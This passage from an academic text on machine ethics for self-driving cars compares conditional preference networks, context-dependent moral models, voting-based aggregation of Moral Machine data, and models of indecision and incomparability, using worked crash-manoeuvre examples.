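A designer can avoid both problems by defining the context using facts that no manoeuvre affects, such as the type of road or the speed limit. The weights are then the same for every candidate, and adding a candidate does not change them. However, when the stakes depend on what the car does next, this approach excludes the distinction that interested Gros and colleagues.

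### Conditional preference networks

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, represents interactions without weights. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004) developed this method in *CP-nets* for preferences that hold "all else being equal" and may depend on one another. Each variable in the network has a table that ranks its possible values, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the second variable's ranking depends on the first variable's value.

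Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist and can vary the gap and its speed:

- A wide gap is better than a narrow one.
- If the gap is wide, passing fast is better than passing slowly, because the car spends less time in the opposite lane.
- If the gap is narrow, passing slowly is better.

The arrow runs from gap to speed. To rank the options, we start from the best combination, a wide gap and high speed, and make one change for the worse at a time. Slowing down gives the second-best combination, narrowing the gap at low speed gives the third, and speeding up with a narrow gap gives the worst.

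A sum of one term for gap and one for speed cannot represent this ranking, because higher speed improves the manoeuvre in one case and worsens it in the other. A utility function with a product term can assign the four options the values 4, 3, 2 and 1. The network contains only the order, so it does not express degree.

A CP-net can also leave options unranked. If passing slowly were better whatever the gap, the statements would not determine whether a fast pass with a wide gap is better than a slow pass with a narrow one. Each is better in one respect, and neither can be reached from the other through a series of single changes that are each for the worse.

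In a network without circular dependencies, finding the best combination is quick. But a car may be unable to carry out that combination, and then it has to compare the feasible ones. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) notes that such comparisons can be computationally hard (NP-hard) even without circular dependencies. This doesn't matter with two variables but could with dozens.

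*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) extends CP-nets to describe when people accept rule-breaking. Its scenarios involve queues instead of traffic. The 301 participants who passed attention checks each read about a queue at a deli, a bathroom or airport security. The 25 scenarios gave different reasons for skipping the queue, such as needing a new spoon or having a flight in 20 minutes. Participants said whether skipping it was acceptable, how it would affect the people involved, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same. Answers to the last question correlated most strongly with judgements of acceptability.

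The share of people who accepted skipping the queue varied gradually between scenarios. Awad and colleagues infer from this that participants did not use a simple rule. But each answer was yes or no, so participants could have produced the same pattern by each following their own simple rule.

Their extended network, called a SEP-net, has three kinds of variables. Scenario variables describe the situation and have no preferred value, evaluation variables estimate the effects, and preference variables represent the judgement. In the cyclist case, the line and the empty lane would be scenario variables, the risk and delay would be evaluation variables, and whether the car may cross the line would be a preference variable. An arrow directly from a scenario variable to a preference variable represents a rule that people apply without considering the effects. The data supported such an arrow for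 location, because judgements at the airport differed from those at the deli and the bathroom.

In the journal version of the study, Awad, Levine, Loreggia and colleagues (2024) report that their model predicted people's judgements better than standard machine learning methods. This is encouraging for structured models, but the structure itself is less certain. The researchers made 2,100 comparisons, covering every pair of scenarios on seven variables, to find out which evaluations depended on the reason for skipping the queue. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 105 would look significant by chance alone.

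### Letting context decide what matters

Franz Dietrich and Christian List offer a more general account in *What Matters and How It Matters* (2017). They represent a moral theory by two components. One specifies, for each context K, the set N(K) of properties that matter there. The other is a weighing relation, which compares sets of properties. If P(x, K) is the set of all properties that option x has in context K, then x is permissible if

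P(x, K) ∩ N(K) is at least as good as P(y, K) ∩ N(K)

for every available option y. The symbol ∩ means that only the properties in both sets count.

In the cyclist case, overtaking has the property of crossing the line, and staying behind has that of delaying traffic. Suppose the weighing relation ranks crossing the line as worse than delaying traffic, and either as worse than having no relevant property. Near a blind bend, both properties matter, so the car should stay behind. On a straight road with an empty opposite lane, perhaps only the delay matters, because the line is there to prevent head-on collisions. Overtaking then has no relevant property and is the only permissible option, even though the weighing relation has not changed.

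This resembles setting a weight to zero in some contexts, but it requires the designer to state why a property matters and when it stops mattering. A property can also refer to the other options. For example, overtaking acquires the property "breaks a rule although a safe, lawful alternative exists" when the road widens ahead. The model can therefore both represent and explain menu dependence.

It can also represent several actions as permissible, if their relevant properties are equally good, or none, if the weighing relation does not rank the best options against each other. Failing to rank two options is different from judging that both are wrong, so the designer has to add a minimum standard to express the second judgement.

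The model's flexibility is also its main weakness, because the model can explain almost any inconsistency in people's judgements by assuming that different properties mattered in different contexts. Ten yes-or-no facts about the road give 1,024 contexts, and the model has to specify the relevant properties for each. It makes testable predictions only if a few general principles determine which properties are relevant in each context.

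### The three families against the five requirements

The table summarises how far each family can meet the requirements, and what a designer would have to add.

| Requirement | Ethical utility function | Tversky-type rule | Priority ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Yes, if the utilities are cardinal. | Only for pairs. The additive difference model gives each comparison a size, but the threshold and elimination rules do not. | Only within a rule. A rulebook grades each violation but has no overall scale. |
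| Insignificance | Yes, with a threshold on the total score. | Yes, but thresholds on single attributes can cause cycles. | Partly. A rule can ignore violations below a minimum, but above it every difference counts. |
| Interaction | Yes, with product terms or context-specific weights. | Only if the designer defines combined attributes, because the rule considers attributes separately. | Only with combined rules or a different priority order in each context. |
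| Menu dependence | Not in the ranking, unless the score uses facts about the other options. | Partly. Elimination by aspects produces the similarity effect, but in how often people choose an option. | No, unless a rule refers to the other options. |
| Permissibility | Yes, with a threshold and a limit on acceptable cost. | Partly. Fixed cut-offs can leave several options or none, but Tversky's own elimination rule always selects one. | Partly. Ties and gaps can leave several best options, but "none" requires an added limit. |

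The threshold on the total score comes from R. Duncan Luce's 1956 work on semiorders. One option counts as better than another only if its total score is lower by more than a fixed amount. Unlike a threshold on a single attribute, this rule cannot cause a cycle, because every step to a better option lowers the total score. The planner can then treat every option within that amount of the best as permissible.

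In the example with three manoeuvres, the costs were 0.32 for braking in lane, 0.25 for swerving to the barrier and 0.27 for crossing the line, including the penalty for breaking the rule. If a manoeuvre is permissible when its cost is within 0.03 of the lowest, swerving and crossing the line are permissible and braking is not. If the designer also limits acceptable cost to 0.20, no manoeuvre is acceptable, but the car must still carry out the least bad one. Adding or removing a manoeuvre can change which of the others are permissible without changing their scores. This accounts for much of the modest menu dependence in ordinary moral reasoning.

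The utility function therefore performs best in this comparison, but only after the designer adds product terms, a threshold and a limit. Each addition needs a number that somebody has to justify.

### Limits of form and limits of data

Some of the gaps in the table come from a method's mathematical form, and more data would not fill them. A sum of separate terms for gap and speed cannot rank the four ways of overtaking as the CP-net does, and a lexicographic list cannot express how much worse one option is overall. A designer can fix this only by changing the formula or describing the options differently.

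A utility function with every possible product term has a separate number for each combination of features, so it can represent any complete and transitive ordering of those combinations. But estimating all those numbers takes a lot of data. With 13 yes-or-no features, there are 8,192 of them. The study by Pflanzer and colleagues had only three features, and each version of a story got about 34 ratings. With four more features and the same total number of ratings, each story would have 128 versions with about two ratings each.

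The same problem affects their comparison of philosophical schools. Besides testing the groups as a whole, the researchers estimated each participant's own weights on agent, deed and consequence. But each person rated only two versions, in two different stories, and two ratings cannot determine three weights. The finding that these weights did not differ between schools therefore means very little.

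Larger samples help, but they do not show which interactions to include. In the analysis of 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions, extra features raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, even though the simple model was badly wrong about choices between people and animals. A rare interaction can matter greatly when it occurs but hardly affects average accuracy.

A designer could instead choose a few interactions for which there is a moral reason and test each one separately. A survey needs only four versions of one story to test whether an empty opposite lane reduces the weight of a double line. With 274 participants, each version would get about 68 ratings.

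Studies of menu dependence and permissibility depend more on the type of question asked than on the number of answers collected. Ten manoeuvres form 45 pairs but 1,013 menus of two or more options, and pairwise choices cannot show whether adding a third option would change which of the two people prefer. They also cannot distinguish cases where people find both actions acceptable from cases where they find neither acceptable. Researchers would have to present larger menus and ask whether each action is acceptable, as well as which one is best.

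## Disagreement, indecision and options that cannot be ranked

A weighted sum of risks ranks every pair of manoeuvres, but the moral judgements behind it may not support a complete ordering. People may disagree about which manoeuvre is better, or one person may be undecided. The manoeuvres may also be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

A small improvement to one option helps to distinguish incomparability from a tie. Suppose someone cannot rank braking in lane (A) and swerving to the barrier (B). If the two are equally good, then lowering the occupant's risk in B from 0.20 to 0.19 should make B better than A. If she still cannot rank them, they were not tied. Either they are incomparable, or she is undecided and might rank them with more thought.

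### A vote among 1.3 million models

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, propose settling disagreement by voting. A car can't poll the public in an emergency, so their four-step system uses statistical models of the voters instead.

1. People compare pairs of outcomes. The researchers used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website.
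2. The software fits a model to each voter's answers. It describes an outcome x by 23 features, mostly counts of the characters involved, and gives voter i a list of weights β_i. The voter chooses x over y with probability Φ(β_i · (x − y)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is close to the logit model, but with normally distributed noise.
3. The software averages the weights of all the voters into one list, β̄.
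4. In an emergency, the car calculates β̄ · x for each available outcome and chooses the highest.

The researchers intend the last step only for cases where the car has no technical solution and the law does not settle the matter.

That step does not seem to involve a vote. Noothigattu and colleagues justify the step with a relation they call swap-dominance. Option x swap-dominates option y if every ranking with x above y has at least as many supporters as the same ranking with x and y swapped. The table adapts one of their examples to 100 voters and the three manoeuvres, with C standing for crossing the solid line.

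| Ranking with B above C | Voters | Same ranking, B and C exchanged | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | 35 | C, B, A | 35 |
| B, A, C | 10 | C, A, B | 10 |
| A, B, C | 10 | A, C, B | 0 |

B swap-dominates C because no row has more voters on the right than on the left. B also swap-dominates A. The Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, selects B with 135 points, against 125 for C and 40 for A. Under plurality voting, which counts only first places, B and C tie with 45 each.

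Noothigattu and colleagues prove that if one option swap-dominates all the others, it is among the winners under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking. In the averaged model, x swap-dominates y exactly when β̄ · x is at least as high as β̄ · y. The car can therefore compare scores instead of running a vote, and the designer doesn't have to choose between voting rules.

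*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) examines two weaker relations that follow from swap-dominance. Under pairwise majority, x beats y if at least as many voters prefer x to y as prefer y to x, which can produce cycles. Under position dominance, x beats y if x has at least as many first places as y, at least as many places in the top two, and so on down the ranking. This relation is transitive but can leave options unranked. For example, if two voters rank the manoeuvres B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then B has more first places but C is more often in the top two, so neither beats the other.

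The voting rules agree when applied to the averaged model, but they may not agree when applied to the individual voters. Suppose two voters have a utility gap of 0.8 in favour of y and a third has a gap of 2 in favour of x. The average gap is 0.13 in favour of x, so the car chooses x. Yet two of the three voters lean towards y, and a voter drawn at random would choose y 53 per cent of the time. The third voter has more influence because her estimated weights are larger, which may only mean that she answered more consistently.

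The website's visitors made about 14 comparisons each. With 23 features, some set of weights will usually match all of a person's answers, and multiplying those weights by ten makes the answers more probable under the model. The data then do not determine how large the weights should be, although the average depends on their size. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few and suggest the hierarchical model by Kim and colleagues as a remedy.

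They tested the averaging step on 3,000 dilemmas. For each, they drew rankings from the individual voter models, found the Borda winner and compared it with the option chosen using the averaged weights. The two agreed in 98.2 per cent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 per cent of those with ten. If the voter models are accurate, then, averaging them rarely changes the winner. The test does not measure their accuracy, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted on a new dilemma with several options. In simulations with known preferences and only ten features, the method picked the right winner among five options 84.3 per cent of the time when given 30 comparisons per voter.

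The learned weights could not rank A, B and C, because the website's dilemmas contain no probabilities or degrees of injury. The result is also an ordinary ethical utility function. Voting justifies its weights, but the function does not represent the disagreement between voters.

### Moral uncertainty and latent classes

Andreia Martinho and colleagues keep some of the disagreement by fitting a latent class model, which assumes that the population consists of a few groups with different weights and estimates each group's weights and size. The system then takes the probability that each group's moral view is right to be that group's share of the population.

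Suppose that 60 per cent of people belong to one class and 40 per cent to another, with these utilities:

| Manoeuvre | Class 1 (60%) | Class 2 (40%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| B: swerve to the barrier | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| C: cross the solid line | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

A car that followed the larger class would swerve, while one that maximised the weighted average would cross the line, an option that neither class likes best but both find acceptable. This compromise is a reasonable way to treat a large minority.

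However, if each class's utility is a weighted sum of the same attributes, averaging the utilities gives the same ranking as averaging the weights. The system then acts as if it had a single list of weights, as in the voting system. That list can still differ from one fitted to everyone's answers at once, and Martinho and colleagues illustrate cases in which a morally uncertain system chooses a different policy from a morally certain one. The classes would matter more if the car used them differently, for example to exclude any manoeuvre that a large class finds abhorrent.

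The average also requires the two classes to use the same scale. If the second class answered more consistently and its estimated utilities were twice as large, A would overtake B, with 0.80 against 0.60. The Borda count avoids this problem because it uses only the rankings. In the example, it gives B 1.2 points, C 1.0 and A 0.8, so the car swerves. But it ignores how strongly the second class objects to swerving.

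A 2023 study applied Borda voting to Moral Machine data and found that the results depended heavily on how the moral principles were formulated. For example, suppose we rank manoeuvres A, B and C under three principles and add up their Borda points, with tied options sharing points. The first principle favours lawful manoeuvres, the second low risk to the occupant, and the third little harm. "Little harm" can naturally mean either a low total risk or few people at risk. With the first meaning, C wins with 3.5 points, against 3 for A and 2.5 for B. With the second, A wins with 4.5 points and C comes last with 1.5.

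Adding or removing options can also change the Borda winner. In another example by Noothigattu and colleagues, half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. The Borda winner is x, but if u and v are removed, it is y. If x, u and v are three nearly identical swerves and y and w are two ways of braking, the car's choice depends on how many variants of each manoeuvre its planner generated. The averaged model, like any utility function, avoids this problem because it scores each option separately.

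### Choices that remain when people vote

Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that voting still requires moral choices. Its appeal is that it seems to let designers avoid taking sides in moral philosophy, but somebody has to decide who may vote, how to record and weigh voters' views, and which procedure to use. They also argue that learning from people's preferences can make matters worse by hiding these decisions inside a trained model.

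They also cite Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no general method of combining rankings can satisfy three modest conditions at once. The group should prefer x to y if everyone does, its ranking of x and y should depend only on how individuals rank those two, and no single voter should always get her way. The system by Noothigattu and colleagues avoids such conflicts by assuming that opinions are scattered around one set of weights. This assumption excludes troublesome patterns of disagreement, such as majority cycles, even if they exist among the actual voters.

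The objection is fair, but it applies less to a readable list of weights than to a neural network trained on human feedback. Noothigattu and colleagues question whether their list should include a character's sex and profession. They want to add ethical and legal principles over time and use the vote only where those principles do not decide the case. The decision to average weights instead of counting votes is harder to notice because it looks like a technical shortcut, but it determined the outcome in the example with three voters.

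Baum and Slavkovik add that some people may deserve a veto instead of one vote among many. They draw on Amartya Sen's condition that certain matters should be left to individuals. In traffic, this condition might support a cyclist's claim that others may not vote to endanger her when she was safe before. That claim would rule out C, however large the majority in favour of it.

### When one person is undecided

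Surveys that force a choice record an answer even from people who have no settled view. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when people can decline to choose. Participants considered which of two patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependants.

In the first study, 60 people had to choose a patient in each of 15 questions, while another 62 could also choose to flip a coin. The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of its 930 answers. If flipping a coin meant that the patients seemed equally deserving, ignoring those answers or counting each as half a vote for each patient should have reproduced the first group's answers, but neither method did.

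| Group and method of counting | Share of votes for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 83.4% |
| Coin allowed, coin flips ignored | 88.7% |
| Coin allowed, coin flips split equally | 77.3% |

To match the forced group, about 71 per cent of the coin flips would have had to go to the more popular patient. Many people who preferred a coin therefore probably leaned towards one patient but did not think this should decide the matter. Both differences were statistically significant, but the test treats each person's 15 answers as independent, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

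McElfresh and colleagues describe a choice between two kidney patients who differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other four. Nearly everyone who had to choose gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but when people could flip a coin instead, most did. A car that learned from the forced choices would consistently favour one person over another because of a trivial difference.

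In the second study, the researchers compared models of why people are undecided. Each model assigns a score to choosing x, choosing y and flipping a coin, and the probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. In the simplest model, the scores are u(x) − u(y), u(y) − u(x) and a constant λ. With λ = 0.5, someone flips a coin 45 per cent of the time when the utilities are equal and 18 per cent of the time when they differ by 2. The other models are based on different reasons for flipping. The researchers fitted each model to 20 answers per person and tested it on another 20. The table shows how often each model fitted a participant best.

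| The person is undecided when | Coin allowed (106 people) | Forced (132 people) |
|---|---|---|
| the options are about equally good | 27% | 20% |
| one option is much better | 10% | 23% |
| both options are bad | 8% | 1% |
| both options are good | 21% | 1% |
| neither option is better on every feature | 0% | 2% |
| (standard logit model) | 5% | 3% |
| (neural network) | 28% | 46% |

No single explanation suited everyone. The percentages are rough because each person gave only 20 answers. For the typical participant who could flip a coin, the neural network predicted new answers worse than random guessing. The model in which people are undecided because one option is much better is also strange. In the forced group, this model and its opposite fitted the typical participant equally well, which suggests that forced answers contain too little information to distinguish the two.

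No participant who could flip a coin was best described by the model in which people are undecided unless one option is better on every feature. Most people seem willing to trade some features against others, so a moral ordering that leaves every conflict between features unresolved would be much less decisive than they are.

### What forced answers hide

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, offer a theory of what forced comparisons fail to capture. They assume that a person has several priorities, each ranking whole decision rules rather than single choices. A priority such as saving the most people can be applied to one case at a time, but applying one such as sharing risk fairly requires knowing what the rule would do in other cases.

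The patented car that moves away from trucks and towards small cars shows the problem. Suppose that in two equally common situations the car must move closer to either a truck or a small car. A woman gives 10 per cent weight to sparing small cars and 90 per cent to dividing the extra risk, so that truck drivers bear it in one situation and small-car drivers in the other.

| Rule | Value to her |
|---|---|
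| Spare the small car in one situation, the truck in the other | 0.95 |
| Always spare the small car | 0.10 |
| Always spare the truck | 0 |

A researcher asks a survey respondent whether an autonomous vehicle should spare the small car or the truck in the first situation. Fairness favours the small car if the rule spares the truck in the second situation, and the truck if it does not. The question does not specify what the rule does in the second situation, so the fairness considerations cancel out and she follows her minor priority, which favours the small car. She answers the question about the second situation in the same way. The researcher concludes that the vehicle should always spare the small car, which is almost the worst rule by her own standards.

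Flanigan and Si prove that no statistical method can recover the weight of such a priority from these comparisons alone. The proof assumes that people consider everything the rule might do elsewhere and treat all the possibilities alike. A real respondent might instead imagine that the car otherwise behaves like today's drivers. A researcher could then learn something about fairness from her answer, but only by knowing what she had imagined. The obvious remedy is to ask people about whole policies as well as single cases. Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly about their priorities and using the answers to interpret the comparisons.

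Their other concern is inner conflict. For each comparison, they add up the evidence for x and the evidence for y separately. A person is indifferent if both totals are small and conflicted if both are large and similar. Suppose someone gives the pedestrian's risk and the occupant's risk a weight of one half each. When she compares B with A, the pedestrian's risk contributes 0.125 in favour of B and the occupant's risk contributes 0.09 in favour of A, a net difference of 0.035. The net difference would be the same between two manoeuvres that differed only by 0.07 in pedestrian risk. A logit model treats these comparisons as equally difficult, although only the first involves sacrificing one person's safety for another's.

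Flanigan and Si ran simulations to estimate how much harm forced answers do. When undecided people chose at random, followed their most important priority or favoured whoever resembled them, the error in the learned weights reached 14 to 24 per cent of the maximum possible. The resulting decisions were still good on average, losing at most 2.6 per cent of the typical difference between the best and worst choices. In the worst case, the loss was between 17 and 39 per cent of the largest such difference. The low average loss is not very reassuring, because rare cases matter a great deal for a crash rule.

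Letting the simulated people report indecision also made learning faster. With a moderate amount of indecision, the error after 100 questions was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced answers and 0.34 when the software discarded undecided answers. Distinguishing conflict from indifference made almost no difference, so one extra answer, "I can't decide", may be enough. However, the simulated people reported their indecision just as the model assumed, and real people may not. There is some evidence that real people do experience indecision. Flanigan and Si examined interviews with 20 people about kidney allocation and found signs of it, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of them.

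### The undominated options

Options can remain incomparable even when everyone agrees and has had time to think. Suppose the designer does not rank lawfulness and the risks to the three people against each other. One manoeuvre then dominates another only if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. If the car could also brake gently, with a pedestrian risk of 0.40 but otherwise like A, A would dominate gentle braking. None of A, B and C dominates another, so all three are undominated.

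A real planner would have far more options left. If 100 candidates had independent random values on each attribute, about 5 would be undominated with two attributes, 14 with three and 28 with four. In a dilemma, where protecting one person tends to endanger another, the number would be higher. The partial order removes options that make pointless sacrifices, but the car needs another way to choose among the rest.

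| Way of completing the choice | Manoeuvre | Pedestrian's risk | Cyclist's risk | Occupant's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake by default | A | 0.30 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Equal lottery | A, B or C | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Lowest total risk | C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Lawful manoeuvres first, then lowest total risk | B | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 |

Baum and Slavkovik mention asking a human or deferring the action as fallbacks when no option is permissible. A car about to crash has no time to ask, and deferring means staying on course, which is itself a manoeuvre.

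Braking is the most natural default. Other road users expect it, engineers can test it thoroughly, and it does not steer the car towards anyone new. But this default also ranks options, because it treats braking as better whenever the partial order does not rank it against the alternative. If a softer barrier lowered the occupant's risk in B from 0.20 to 0.03, A would still be undominated because its occupant risk is 0.02. The car would still brake and leave the pedestrian with a risk of 0.30 instead of 0.05. A default is therefore easier to defend when the partial order leaves few options unranked.

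A lottery gives everyone some chance of protection. McElfresh and colleagues report that many philosophers accept a coin flip when the claims on both sides are equal, and that their study participants also flipped a coin when the claims were unequal. The car would have to draw only once per emergency, because a new draw at every planning step could make it change direction repeatedly. It would also have to treat near-identical trajectories as one option.

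A more serious problem is that a lottery can be worse for everyone than an option it leaves out. An even lottery between A and B gives the pedestrian a risk of 0.175 and the occupant a risk of 0.11. Suppose swerving part of the way would reduce these risks to 0.15 and 0.10. Neither A nor B dominates this manoeuvre, yet both people would be safer with it than with the lottery. A designer who wants to randomise should therefore first check whether an available compromise is better for everyone.

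A secondary rule avoids randomness, but it may make the partial order redundant. The manoeuvre with the lowest total risk is always undominated, unless another has the same total, so a car that removes dominated options before minimising total risk will behave exactly like one that only minimises total risk. The partial order still has some value as a record, since investigators can use it to distinguish cases where one manoeuvre was better in every respect from those where the car relied on a convention. A secondary rule that puts lawful manoeuvres first does change the choice, but it means the designer has ranked lawfulness above safety.

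In 2023, Yoo proposed building conflicting priorities into two types of vehicle, so that no car has to reconcile them. In the running example, one type might brake and the other swerve to the barrier. Each type would then follow a complete and predictable ordering rather than an average that nobody holds. When buyers disagree, this seems better than imposing a compromise on all of them.

It does less for people outside the car, who cannot choose which type they meet. If half the cars were of each type, a pedestrian's average risk in this emergency would be 0.175, the same as if every car flipped a coin. That risk would also depend on how many of each type were sold. Bonnefon and colleagues found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but would rather ride in cars that protected their passengers. If buyers acted on that preference, most cars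 would soon be the type that brakes, and pedestrians would bear most of the risk. A regulator could fix the share of each type, but would then have to decide how to divide the risk between pedestrians and occupants, which is the question the two types were meant to leave open.
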